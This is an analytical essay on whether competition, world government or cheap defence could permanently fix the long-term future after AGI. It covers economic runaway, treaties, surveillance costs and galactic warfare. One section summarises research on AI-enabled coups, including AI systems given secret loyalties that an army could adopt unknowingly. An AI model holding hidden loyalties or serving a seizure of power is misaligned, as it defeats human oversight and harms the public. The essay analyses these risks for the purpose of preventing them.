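If competition continues, nobody gets to choose the outcome, but someone might still predict it. Hanson makes a specific prediction in *On Evolved Values*. Evolution favours creatures that do whatever leaves more descendants in the long run. Humans do this through a confused mixture of habits and desires, which worked well enough where our ancestors lived. Hanson thinks that in more varied environments it would be more effective to know that one wants descendants and to work out how to get them. With enough further evolution, he expects our descendants, whether biological or artificial, to want descendants in this direct way.

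He thinks a government that controlled reproduction might not prevent this, because selection would favour those who were good at gaining influence over the government. The only way he sees to prevent it is to stop evolution or slow it drastically, which would require a strong civilisation-wide government and would risk gradual decay.

Assadi calls the wider possibility an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy and less well fed than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land. Their growing populations won the fights over territory, and over thousands of years almost everyone became a farmer, without anyone having to want that result.

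He describes two ways it could happen again. In one, technology stops advancing and whatever practices are most competitive at that point persist indefinitely. In the other, competition changes what people want. Digital minds that can be edited and copied might evolve very quickly to enjoy work or fear failure more. If their descendants later managed to end the competition and choose a future, they would choose it with values that competition had already altered.

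It is uncertain how much of this anyone could predict. Hanson added a note to *On Evolved Values* saying that there may be many possible equilibria, including some in which maximising descendants happens to promote other values. Carlsmith doubts that competitors form a single ranking from weakest to strongest. A shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, they could keep replacing one another indefinitely. Someone could correctly forecast that the galaxy will belong to creatures good at acquiring resources and still know very little about their politics, their religion or whether they are conscious.

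In his 2022 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson treats this process and a takeover by one immortal power as separate routes to fixed values. Even if digital minds can live forever, it doesn't follow that one power will take over, since it is easy to imagine immortals competing with one another. Hanson gives the example of bacteria, which compete, and which biologists until recently thought were individually immortal.

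Two of Karnofsky's three futures match the two routes. Governments can make whatever they choose permanent only if essentially every source of change, including war, disappears. If war alone remains, competition decides the outcome. The third future, "true dynamism", follows neither route, and someone might have to protect it by enforcing some diversity or even randomness. But anyone who did that permanently would need much of the power and stability that a permanent tyrant needs.

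Karnofsky asks readers to imagine that all three are equally likely. The long future would then have a two-thirds chance of becoming predictable in outline, but only a one-third chance of taking a form some government chose. So an argument that competition will select for certain traits supports a forecast about the long future, but not one of permanent rule. It supports lock-in this century only if some event this century settles that competition will continue.

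People who expect that outcome disagree about whether to prevent it. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against locusts, but he finds the necessary control frightening. He compares that control to Cronus eating his children so that none could overthrow him. Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster if people gave central organisations the power to regulate competition.

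Assadi offers a way to estimate how likely competition is to decide things. He considers three escapes: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, and a strong advantage for defenders. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

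This ignores extinction and AI takeover, so Assadi multiplies the result by the chance of avoiding both. He doesn't put numbers on the terms. If they are equal, each must be below about 0.37 for their product to be below 5%. Each escape must then have at least about a 63% chance of happening if the earlier ones have failed.

Christiano's idea is that aims can survive competition because everyone competes equally well. This adds a fourth escape only if competition eventually eases enough for people to spend resources on what they value, and it is hard to see why it would ease without one of Assadi's three conditions. Those conditions also matter to anyone who predicts that a society will deliberately lock itself in using more than trivial resources, because that society has to escape competition before its own stability can make much difference.

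## Could a civilisation-wide government carry the claim?

World government is the first of Assadi's three escapes from competition. A government with no outside rival can spend half its output on control, ban better AI designs because it doesn't trust them, and stop growing, all without losing territory to a competitor. This route supports the claim only if somebody forms such a government, the government keeps its position, and it then chooses to make something permanent.

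### Uniting by degrees

Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to farming towns, then to large empires, and then to a world economy with one or a few superpowers. Assadi thinks it may be reasonable to extrapolate from this trend to one government at the top, but he also notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. *AGI and Lock-in* gives that less weight, because the technology to govern a planet hasn't existed for long. The extrapolation isn't strong either, because the trend has only a few steps.

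Countries might unite gradually and by choice. Hanson has argued that national elites are merging into a single global elite, and Assadi mentions that very different countries have similar rules on human cloning. But international bodies mostly can't use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it thinks is building a bomb, but it can't make the country stop.

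International agreement on AI is weaker still. Governments have signed declarations at several AI summits, but these are voluntary and nobody can enforce them.

A world government may not grow out of any existing institution, though. Assadi imagines someone in 600 AD asking whether one state would ever control the whole Middle East and North Africa. That person would probably have studied the Persian and Byzantine empires and failed to foresee the rise of Islam. The example is a good reason not to rule out a world government, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

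Hanson's own argument, in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, is based on geography. If nearly all ems live in one or a few crowded cities, a ruler has to hold only a few sites. Crowding also helps a government control its own population, since more people overhear each conversation and the authorities are always close by. But two cities could still be bitter rivals, so concentration makes conquest or union easier without explaining why either would happen.

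### Could one country pull far enough ahead?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" simply by growing, without attacking anybody or breaking any international norm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that term for a lead large enough for complete world domination.

Two economies that grow at the same steady percentage keep the same relative size. After AGI, growth might instead get faster as the economy gets larger, and then a lead that stays fixed in years keeps increasing in output. As a simple example, let output be *Y* = *k*/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the date in years, so that output shoots up as *t* approaches *T*. Suppose that a follower moves along exactly the same curve, one year behind. The leader's output divided by the follower's is then

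(*T* − *t* + 1)/(*T* − *t*).

| Time left before *T* | Growth in the leader's output so far | Leader's output divided by follower's | Leader's share of their combined output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | none | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 year | tenfold | 2 | 67% |
| 5 weeks | a hundredfold | 11 | 92% |
| 4 days | a thousandfold | 101 | 99% |

No real economy can reach *T*, where output would be infinite, so the leader's final share depends on how far growth gets before physical limits stop it. If the follower has similar resources, it reaches the same limits a year later and catches up, unless the leader has used that year to prevent this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that the leader might do so by seizing sources of power that nobody has exploited yet.

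Davidson's conclusion is consistent with this. According to the summary in Forethought's newsletter, the leading country could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to. He sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force, which is a large omission. A rival that foresaw the outcomes in the third and fourth rows of the table would have strong reason to attack, steal the technology or demand a share while it still could.

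Slower acceleration might also be enough. Assadi points out that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and suggests that something similar could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. But Britain's economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15% to only about 76%. Reaching 95% would take relative growth of about 108-fold.

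Even 95% of world output might not be enough to conquer the world. Assadi notes that North Korea has about one-twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than one-twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. But if only one country learned to block nuclear missiles, it might be able to conquer the others without being much richer.

Hanson doubts that any single project could leap so far ahead. In a 2008 debate with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, he asked where AI would fall on a scale with familiar technologies, and why anyone should put it at the winner-take-all end. He usually argues that progress comes mostly from modest innovations by many teams, which rivals can copy, buy or trade. In his 2022 post on Overcoming Bias, he called MacAskill "way too confident" about the chance of anything like foom soon.

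MacAskill's 2025 essay for Forethought relies on a weaker assumption than foom. He expects one country, or a coalition of allies, to become far more powerful than all others, because when growth is accelerating even a small lead could soon become decisive. Hanson had complained that this kind of slower scenario was missing. The scenario still depends on other countries staying behind, and several might accelerate in quick succession.

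A report from RAND sets out the same disagreement in economic terms. On one view, rivals imitate and invest until any early lead in AGI disappears, and the only uncertainty is how quickly this happens. On the other view, AGI differs from earlier technologies in ways that could let the leader entrench itself permanently. RAND notes that these debates often rest on competing intuitions. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists "not much" as one possible outcome of the first AGI, in which bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up.

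### Seizing power with AI

A small group might also take control of a country from within. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking. Today the leader of a coup needs many people to help, or at least to stand aside. AI could do their work and be loyal to one person. It could also have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so an army might adopt a system without knowing whom it served. And a few people might have capabilities that nobody else had.

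According to the report, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects, and even established democracies are at risk. A head of state has an advantage because the army already takes orders from that office. Each step of a plot could be ambiguous enough that officials would find it safest to do nothing, and courts and elections might be too slow to stop a process that AI had sped up.

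*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further and warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence overthrows any political or military authority. This assumes that the superintelligence is far stronger than everything that could oppose it, including other AI.

This research makes a sudden seizure of power in one country more believable. But it deals with what AI would make possible and who would gain, and there is no completed coup of this kind to study. A successful plotter would control only one country, which would then have to dominate the rest. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore supports the claim about civilisation-wide rule mainly when combined with the argument about a decisive lead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment. Someone who predicts that outcome also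 has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail.

### A treaty that enforces itself

Rivals who can't defeat each other might agree to share control. War destroys things that both sides would rather keep, so in principle there is usually some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. Assadi describes two reasons why states fail to reach it. They can't commit to keeping a promise, and they can't always prove how strong they are without becoming weaker. The United States, for example, might struggle to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without revealing how to destroy them.

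*AGI and Lock-in* speculates that AI could solve the problem of broken promises. Countries with different values would jointly design AI systems that represent a compromise between them, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes a version in which both countries verify that every military and police AI on either side will obey the treaty. This would create a civilisation-wide authority over whatever the treaty covered, even if both governments kept control of everything else.

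Verification is the difficult part, because each side would need to determine an AI's aims from its internal workings reliably enough to stake its survival on the result, and today's tools are far less reliable than that. The secret loyalties that *AI-Enabled Coups* describes would be just as dangerous here, because either country could try to hide one in the shared system. Both countries might also want the treaty to expire. MacAskill expects some such treaties to appeal to both parties, because they would avoid the losses of conflict, but adds that they need not last indefinitely.

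In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson writes that he has long thought some kind of world government "pretty likely eventually". But he considers existing forms of government too incompetent and too unpopular at that scale to be an immediate concern, and thinks that any world government built on them probably wouldn't last long. So he accepts that his first condition may well be met, and disagrees with MacAskill mainly about when and how.

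### The dominant institution

*AGI and Lock-in* gives the most detailed argument that such a government could keep its position. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of reliably loyal AI agents, and tries to stay in power as long as possible.

If loyal AI does all the essential work, from running power stations to commanding the army, nobody can bring the institution down by going on strike or deserting. Its enemies have to act against it, and loyal AI can watch for that. A serious attempt would probably take many suspicious steps, and whenever the institution noticed it had missed one, it could improve its defences. The three authors don't think administration would be a barrier either, since China already governs close to a fifth of the world's people.

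They estimate the cost of an extreme version, in which every person has a full-time AI guard. In 2022, renting eight A100 chips cost about $10 an hour, and together the chips probably did at least as many calculations per second as a human brain. At that price, guarding 8 billion people around the clock would cost about $88,000 per person per year, or $700 trillion in total, roughly seven times the world's output at the time. The chips that existed could also have run at most a few million guards. But the price of computing has historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. A 300-fold fall would reduce the annual bill to about $2.3 trillion, while a sixfold fall would leave it at about $117 trillion, still more than the world produced in 2022.

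The authors expect AGI to make computing cheaper and the world much richer, and they expect AI systems to far outnumber people. If there were a hundred loyal AIs for every human, assigning one to guard each person would take only 1% of them. So if AGI arrives, their argument that surveillance would be affordable seems sound. Watching disloyal AI would be harder, because a guard may not understand what a more capable system is doing. The institution might have to keep the best AI for itself, or ban anything better than its own.

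Complete surveillance may also be unnecessary. They think the institution might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power, or leaving for parts of space that it doesn't control. Since the population couldn't threaten a government run by loyal AI, most censorship would be pointless, and people might even keep the vote.

The argument makes two large assumptions, that the institution's dominance is uncontested and that its AI is reliably loyal. The arguments about growth, coups and treaties have to establish the first, and the second depends on preserving an AI's aims over very long periods. If both hold, the conclusion that nobody would overthrow the institution is believable for the people and weapons its guards can watch.

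The authors say they are most uncertain about cybersecurity. A hack that would be a local problem in a world of many governments might be worldwide under a single government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains that hacking differs from other attacks because it can give the attacker control of the victim's weapons as well as disable them. An army of perfectly obedient robots would be especially vulnerable, since anyone who could forge its orders would control all of it.

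### Factions and rot

One defence is to split the army between systems with different designs and suppliers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* similarly advises governments to protect against coups by buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers. But this would also give several groups some control over the army, and they could come into conflict. A ruler who removed those groups would reduce the risk of a split but be more exposed to a single flaw.

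A coalition would have this problem from the beginning. Its members might cooperate against a common rival and quarrel once the rival was gone. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson writes that as the threat of outside competition weakens, politicians are freer to focus on internal conflicts and on extracting wealth. A world government would also have to hold together more varied places and cultures, which could lead to armed rebellion. Loyal AI could put down a rebellion by the public, but it wouldn't settle a dispute between founders who each had their own AI.

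Hanson's main concern in that post is rot. He extends his argument about software to legal systems, which also become more complex and harder to change, and to industries, which innovate much less when very few firms control them. He thinks strict, globally coordinated regulation has greatly increased the cost of nuclear power. He leaves open whether a world government would be more like these systems than like an open market or an ecosystem, and asks whether keeping global institutions simple and modular would be enough to prevent rot.

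Rot would probably shorten a world government's life, but it's unclear by how much. An inefficient firm goes bankrupt because its customers can go elsewhere, whereas a world government's subjects have no alternative. Decay would end such a government only if it broke apart or could no longer stop a rival from forming. In the same post, Hanson lists entrenchment against resistance among the risks of global governance, so he sees the lack of competition as both causing decay and protecting the government from its consequences.

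Hanson's later post *Our Likely Future Filter* leans more towards entrenchment. He argues that once innovation has run out, a world government no longer needs to be flexible and only has to maintain its existing abilities. Readers objected that nothing humans build lasts anywhere near half a billion years, and that a culture without competitors should drift, as Hanson himself believes. He replied to one of them that a stable government might appear only after civilisation had risen and fallen many times. That is a reasonable defence of the long-run forecast, but it makes an early lock-in less likely.

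Even a very durable government could fall far short of what the claim needs. As Assadi points out, a government that ruled for a million years and then broke up into competing states would have lasted for only a tiny part of the time left to life on Earth.

### The limits of central rule in space

A government that spread to other stars would communicate slowly with its distant settlements, and no technology is likely to change that. Nothing travels faster than light, so a settlement 50 light-years away would wait a century for an answer to a question. Across the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light-years wide, the wait would be about 200,000 years.

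If a settlement 100 light-years away rebelled, the capital would hear about it a century later. A fleet sent immediately at half the speed of light would take another 200 years to get there. If the rebels' economy grew by 2% a year over those 300 years, it would end up about 380 times larger.

The government would therefore have to send its control along with the settlers, which is why *AGI and Lock-in* has each settlement preserve the founding aims on its own. But this produces many separate governments with the same aims. If one of them drifted, the others would again have an outside rival, and their safety would depend on whether it had enough resources to attack them. At galactic scale, the argument from a single government therefore also relies on defence taking fewer resources than attack.

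Alternatively, the government could stay small. The three authors note that a civilisation that only wanted to outlive the Earth could settle a few neighbouring star systems, with delays of only a few years. It would then have to stop everyone else from leaving, because a group that got away could build a civilisation strong enough to come back and threaten it.

Hanson considers a similar choice in *Our Likely Future Filter*, where he asks what could prevent life on Earth from ever becoming a civilisation visible from far away. If expeditions leave freely, the galaxy becomes varied and competitive, and the colonists' descendants may one day fight for control of the Earth. Earth's government could try to constrain the colonists forever, which he calls "crazy hard", or forbid them to leave. Hanson thinks such a ban is the biggest obstacle to reaching the stars, ahead of a catastrophe from which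 civilisation never recovers.

A single successful departure could defeat a ban. To have an even chance of lasting the half-billion years in which he thinks Earth can still support advanced life, a ban would have to keep the chance of an escape to about 1.4 in a billion per year or less. A ban that held would be a lock-in by most definitions, but it would leave the rest of the galaxy empty, whereas the *Most Important Century* roadmap predicts stable civilisations across it.

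### Would the government choose permanence?

A world ruler can still hand over power, or think for a long time before deciding anything. MacAskill accepts this in his essay for Forethought, and says that even a global dictatorship could in principle leave the range of possible futures open. He still thinks it would have lasting effects, because dictators often want to entrench themselves and needn't listen to anyone who disagrees. He adds that someone who seizes the world is more likely than most people to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. These are good reasons to fear a dictator, but they apply less well to a world government formed by treaty, which might have elections, many leaders and a way to amend its rules.

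*AGI and Lock-in* offers a reason why even moderate rulers might be tempted by permanence. If AGI makes change dangerously fast, human leaders may have to make the world much more stable just to live out their natural lifespans. They might build systems to enforce international agreements or to keep checking the AI that runs essential services. Once those systems exist, making the arrangement last many times longer could take little extra effort, although the paper allows that each further gain in stability might instead take more effort than the last.

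The rulers could make only a few things permanent, though. The same paper mentions groups who are so unsure what they want that they would protect only the conditions for future people to decide. A government like that could rule forever and leave nearly every value open. This would count as a lock-in of who rules, but knowing about it would do little to help a forecaster predict what the galaxy will be like.

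MacAskill's own proposal in *What We Owe the Future* comes close to this. He would like humanity to go through a "long reflection", a stable period of perhaps many centuries in which people are safe from catastrophe and work out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. To keep options open, he suggests international rules to prevent any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law prevents one company from dominating a market. He admits to a "lock-in paradox", since humanity would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

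Hanson objects on Overcoming Bias that a body able to stop countries from outgrowing each other for centuries could itself become the permanent central power. He also suspects that many people want such regulation because they believe they already know the best values and worry that those values would lose in competition.

This is a serious objection, because the body would need much the same powers whether its purpose was reflection or tyranny. But it doesn't show that creating the body would be a mistake. Suppose the chance of a bad lock-in is 10% without the body, and the body would halve it as long as nobody captured it. Creating the body would then reduce the danger only if the chance of capture was below about 5%. Neither writer estimates the chance of capture.

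Competence could make things worse. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries about futarchy, a system he invented in which people choose the goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. A world futarchy might avoid the incompetence that he expects to bring down ordinary world governments. If its goal was to preserve itself while pleasing its residents, it might be very good at preventing rivals, even while its comfortable population shrank towards extinction.

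### Other civilisations

Hanson's last objection to permanent rule is that a civilisation-wide government would eventually face outside rivals anyway. In 2021 he and three co-authors published a model of "grabby aliens", civilisations that expand quickly, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilisations from arising there.

The model assumes that a planet must go through several very unlikely steps before it produces intelligent life. If there are *n* such steps, the chance that all have happened by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. With six steps, only about one in a million of the civilisations that ever arise on long-lived planets would appear in the first tenth of their planet's habitable life. Some stars may keep planets habitable for trillions of years, so most civilisations ought to appear far in the future, and humans seem to have appeared strangely early.

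Hanson and his co-authors explain this by supposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for later arrivals, so a civilisation like ours has to appear early. Since we see no grabby civilisations, the nearest must still be far away. On their model, our descendants would most likely meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. *AGI and Lock-in*, citing later work on the same model, says that the wait is probably billions of years even on assumptions that favour aliens.

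In a published criticism, philosophers compare this reasoning to the doomsday argument, which infers from our early place among all humans who will ever live that there won't be many more. Both arguments treat our early position as new evidence, but we have always known roughly when we live. Our ordinary estimate of how likely aliens are to fill the universe should therefore already account for it, and using it again would count it twice. The critics add that fast-expanding civilisations might be hard to see, perhaps because leaving their surroundings alone helps them coexist with others. If so, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence of how far away they are.

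Hanson's billion years is therefore a rough guess that depends on a disputed inference. Contact might come sooner, or never. The possibility of contact still matters for the longest claims, because Karnofsky's tens of billions of years are at least five times the top of the model's range. Someone who gives the grabby scenario a 50% chance, and thinks contact would end a government's rule half the time, should reduce their probability that the government lasts 10 billion years by a quarter. Their probability that it lasts a million years would hardly change.

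Contact could also eventually become impossible. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, in about 150 billion years space will have expanded so much that nobody can travel beyond a few dozen of the nearest galaxies. A single institution that controlled such a group of galaxies by then would never meet an outsider again. If it met aliens before then, its survival until that time would depend on how hard it was for either side to take territory the other already held.

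## Could cheap defence carry the claim?

A society with rivals could still stay the same indefinitely if taking its territory required more resources than any of them could spare. This is the second of the two situations Hanson described in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*. It doesn't require anyone to unite the world or the galaxy, but defence has to take far fewer resources than attack wherever people or their successors end up living, and this has to remain true.

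### What the cost ratio measures

Political scientists have studied the balance between attack and defence for decades, largely to explain why countries that want peace still end up in arms races and wars. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, separates two questions. The first is how much a country has to spend on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait. The second question matters for surprise attacks, but the first matters more for permanence, because rivals with millions of years to prepare can build whatever forces they like.

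Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If this ratio, *r*, is 3, an attacker has to spend $3 to overcome every $1 of defences.

They were partly answering critics who thought that nobody could measure this ratio, and measuring it is certainly difficult. Governments usually learn the ratio by fighting, and they often guess wrong beforehand. Bismarck won his wars quickly and fairly cheaply. Jervis describes how European leaders before 1914 expected the next war to go the same way, but it brought four years of trench warfare.

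Records of old battles don't settle the matter either. In data from The Dupuy Institute, attackers won more than half of land battles when they had between 1 and 1.5 times the defender's force, and 83% when they had between 2.5 and 3 times. These figures don't show that *r* is close to 1, because a commander can gather troops at one point while the enemy guards a whole border. An army that is smaller overall may still outnumber the enemy three to one in the battle it chooses. Counting soldiers also leaves out the cost of fortifications and of getting the attackers to the battle.

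The ratio can also change with the amount both sides spend. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* uses simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, and finds that in both cases extra spending favours attackers at first and defenders later. A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender hasn't found and fixed, and the expected number of these is

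100 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

If both sides make little effort and *p* is 1%, the attacker has about one usable flaw. The attacker has 25 when *p* is 50%, and about one again when *p* is 99%. If war in space follows this pattern, very rich societies might be safer than their poorer ancestors.

Some analysts reject the idea of a single balance. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* treats it as the most important misconception in the debate. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, for example, Cogan and Panda argue that drones could help Taiwan wear down an invading force and disrupt its supplies, but only if Taiwan can buy them cheaply, keep producing them and change how its forces fight. So *r* depends on who is fighting, with what and over what, and a claim that "defence wins" in some future setting needs to specify all three.

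### How large the ratio has to be

Suppose a locality spends *D* on defence and its enemies can spend *A* on attacking it. They need to spend *rD* to take it, so it is safe if

*rD* > *A*.

Now suppose there are *N* equal powers, each able to spend the same amount *M*, and all the others join against one. Then *D* is *M* and *A* is (*N* − 1)*M*, so the lone defender is safe only if

*r* > *N* − 1.

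| Number of equal powers | *r* needed if all the others attack together | If a third of the others attack | If all attack and the defender can spend only half as much as each of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | (only one rival exists) | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 333 | 1,998 |

The last column would apply to a regime that spent half its military budget on watching its own people. For powers of unequal size, the condition becomes *r* > (1 − *s*)/*s*, where *s* is the defender's share of everyone's military resources. A power with 30% of the total needs an *r* above about 2.3, while one with 1% needs an *r* above 99.

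Slow growth makes the requirement stricter. A society that gave up a tenth of its growth rate while a rival grew a trillionfold would end up about one-sixteenth of the rival's size, so it would need an *r* of about 16 to be safe from that one rival. If it gave up half its growth rate, it would need an *r* of a million. Cheap defence can therefore protect a society that gives up a little growth to stay the same, but probably not one that falls very far behind.

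An alliance of everyone against one is the worst case, but it might never form. Governments may share a norm against conquest. Each attacker would also have to send forces away from home, and its own allies might take advantage of their absence. The attack could also use more resources than it gains. Suppose a star system holds 100 units of resources, its owner spends 20 on defence and *r* is 10. Taking the system would then take 200 units. A thousand neighbours could easily raise that much between them, but they would lose 100 overall. If they only want resources, any *r* above 5 is enough to make the attack a net loss, however many of them there are.

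This reasoning fails against enemies who aren't trying to make a profit. Anders Sandberg gives the example of a civilisation that cares only about preventing suffering. It might want to deprive a neighbour of resources because it thinks the neighbour's use of them causes pain. Norms can also increase the number of attackers, since a permanent tyranny that tortured its subjects would give every decent government nearby a reason to join a war against it.

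Jervis adds, more optimistically, that a strong advantage for defenders makes countries less afraid of each other. They don't have to strike first, and several can be secure at the same time. But the advantage belongs to whoever holds the ground, including a conqueror. Once the German army had dug itself into northern France in 1914, strong defences made it very hard for the British and French to remove it.

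### Earth and the solar system

One argument from history is that new technology rarely changes the balance between attack and defence much. The share of people who die in war each year has varied enormously since 1400 but shows almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet neither hackers nor defenders have won. This may be because every attacker also has to defend. An army must hold the land it captures, and hackers must protect their own computers.

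Death rates are a poor measure of *r*, though. They depend on how many lives people will sacrifice before they give up, and the First World War killed millions when defenders had a large advantage. Encryption is also a clear exception to the pattern. Governments read one another's secret messages during the Second World War, but today anyone can download encryption that probably no government can break directly.

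If the historical argument is right anyway, it counts against lock-in on Earth, because it implies that conquest will stay about as feasible as it has always been. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill accepts that past periods of strong defence were temporary, since attackers eventually found answers to castles and trenches. He thinks advanced technology could make defence's advantage both extreme and persistent. Technological maturity would at least stop new weapons from changing the balance between attack and defence, but that balance could then permanently favour attackers.

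Nuclear weapons complicate the question on Earth because they make it easy to destroy a country without making it easy to conquer one. A regime that can retaliate may be safe from invasion even if its army is weak, but only as long as it never faces an enemy who is willing to accept the retaliation or able to block it.

Sandberg thinks distance makes people safer in space. A missile fired at someone on Mars would take months to arrive, giving the target time to move. But in Earth orbit everything is close together and moving very fast, so lasers, missiles and debris would all be very dangerous. He concludes that war looks unlikely on some scales but not on others. It might become harder as people first move out into space, easier as they get better at interstellar travel, and harder again once a conflict spans a galaxy. He stresses that this is uncertain and depends partly on physics.

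Distance doesn't help much against a siege. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* considers a war between planets, where the distance and the energy required might rule out a full assault. The two sides could still bomb cargo ships, cut off supplies and jam radio signals until one gave up. A settlement on Mars would be too fragile to start a war until its inhabitants had made the planet habitable, and for the same reason it would probably do badly in a siege. Britain had a similar weakness. It was hard to invade, but as Jervis points out, it depended on imports and so also had to keep the sea lanes open. A locality that relies on cheap defence should be able to feed and power itself.

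### Three weapons for a war between galaxies

In an essay from November 2025, which Wiblin presented in a video the following year, the AI researcher Beren Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, a neighbouring galaxy about 2.5 million light-years away. Each galaxy belongs to a single civilisation that uses the energy of all its stars and has already invented everything worth inventing. The two civilisations are about equally strong, and neither can travel faster than light or otherwise get around the known laws of physics.

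Most of the argument depends on delays. A laser beam travels at the speed of light, so the target gets no warning, but the attacker has to aim using light that left the target long ago. If the distance is *L* light-years, the information is 2*L* years old when the beam arrives. A missile can steer as it approaches, but it travels more slowly than the light from its own launch. If its speed is a fraction *v* of the speed of light, a defender who sees the launch has *L*(1/*v* − 1) years to prepare.

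| Distance | Age of the laser's aiming information on arrival | Longest warning of a missile at 90% of light speed | At 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth to Mars (12 light-minutes) | 24 minutes | 80 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Sun to the nearest star | 8 years | 6 months | 15 days |
| Across the Milky Way | 200,000 years | 11,000 years | 1,000 years |
| Milky Way to Andromeda | 5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

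**Lasers.** An attacker could build power stations around its stars and turn their output into beams that all converge on one target. Millidge imagines about 10³⁵ watts arriving at a spot a few hundred kilometres across. It takes about 10³² joules to blow the Earth apart, so the beams could do it in about a thousandth of a second. (Wiblin says a few microseconds, which doesn't match these figures.)

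An anonymous critic, in *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that light spreads out as it travels. A beam of wavelength λ from a mirror of width *D* covers a spot with a radius of about

1.22 × λ*L*/*D*.

Millidge thinks mirrors thousands of kilometres wide would be enough. For near-infrared light and a spot 300 kilometres in radius, the formula gives a mirror about 100 million kilometres wide, two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. (The critic's own figure is at least a thousand times larger, which seems to be a mistake.) With mirrors 1,000 kilometres wide, only about one part in 20 million of the energy would hit the Earth, but the same 10³⁵ watts would still destroy it in about six hours. So the objection shows that a laser attack would need far more energy, but doesn't rule one out.

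A space habitat's best defence is to move. If it changed its velocity by one metre per second in a random direction after the light used to aim at it had left, then, ignoring gravity, it could be anywhere within 160 billion kilometres of its expected position when the beam arrived 5 million years later. Covering that area with spots 300 kilometres in radius would take about 280 quadrillion shots, or nearly 9 million years at a thousand shots per second. If the attacker were at the nearest star, covering the possible positions would take fewer than a million shots, or 13 minutes at the same rate.

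Stars and planets can't dodge like this, so Millidge recommends that a cautious civilisation take the hydrogen out of its stars and share it among billions of habitats on changing orbits, each with enough fuel to run for billions of years. Attacking them would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". He also suggests hiding important facilities behind a black hole, but the critic points out that a black hole's gravity bends light around it and can focus the beam on whatever is behind it.

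High-speed missiles hit their targets at close to the speed of light, so they need no explosives. They can look for targets and correct their course as they approach, which makes them the natural weapon against moving habitats. An attacker might make them cold and dark to avoid detection, send decoys, and have each missile split into many pieces near the end of its flight.

A defender only needs to push a missile slightly off course to make it miss. The critic argues that even this is harder than it sounds, because pushing a million-tonne missile 100 kilometres off course during its last light-hour would take about 10²⁰ joules. But launching the missile at 90% of light speed takes about 10²⁶ joules, a million times more, so the critic's own figure supports Millidge's conclusion. The defender does need to have seen the missile before that last light-hour. If it first sees the missile from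 a light-hour away, it has less than seven minutes left and must push about 20 times harder. Launching the missile would still take tens of thousands of times more energy than deflecting it.

Such a number would be the wrong value for *r*, though, because the attacker can choose its targets, while the defender has to keep sensors and lasers ready everywhere, perhaps for millions of years before anyone fires at it. Keeping them ready could take far more resources than any one interception. Millidge would put sentry posts far outside the galaxy and scatter dust clouds along likely routes to damage incoming missiles and make them easier to see.

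A ship sent to take territory must eventually slow down, and if it brakes with rockets, it must carry the fuel all the way. If its exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, slowing down from 90% of light speed requires about 2.5 million kilograms at the start of braking for every kilogram that remains at the end. The exhaust also points towards the defenders, which makes the ship visible to them, possibly for thousands of years. The critic notes that a magnetic sail could brake against the thin gas between galaxies without fuel, but it would also give off visible radiation.

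The survivors would then face an established civilisation with all its industry nearby. Millidge thinks the attackers would do better to wear down the defences first and then send in small self-copying machines. These would build their own weapons inside the defender's galaxy, where the delays are much shorter. A defender would have to find and destroy nearly all of them, even during a bombardment.

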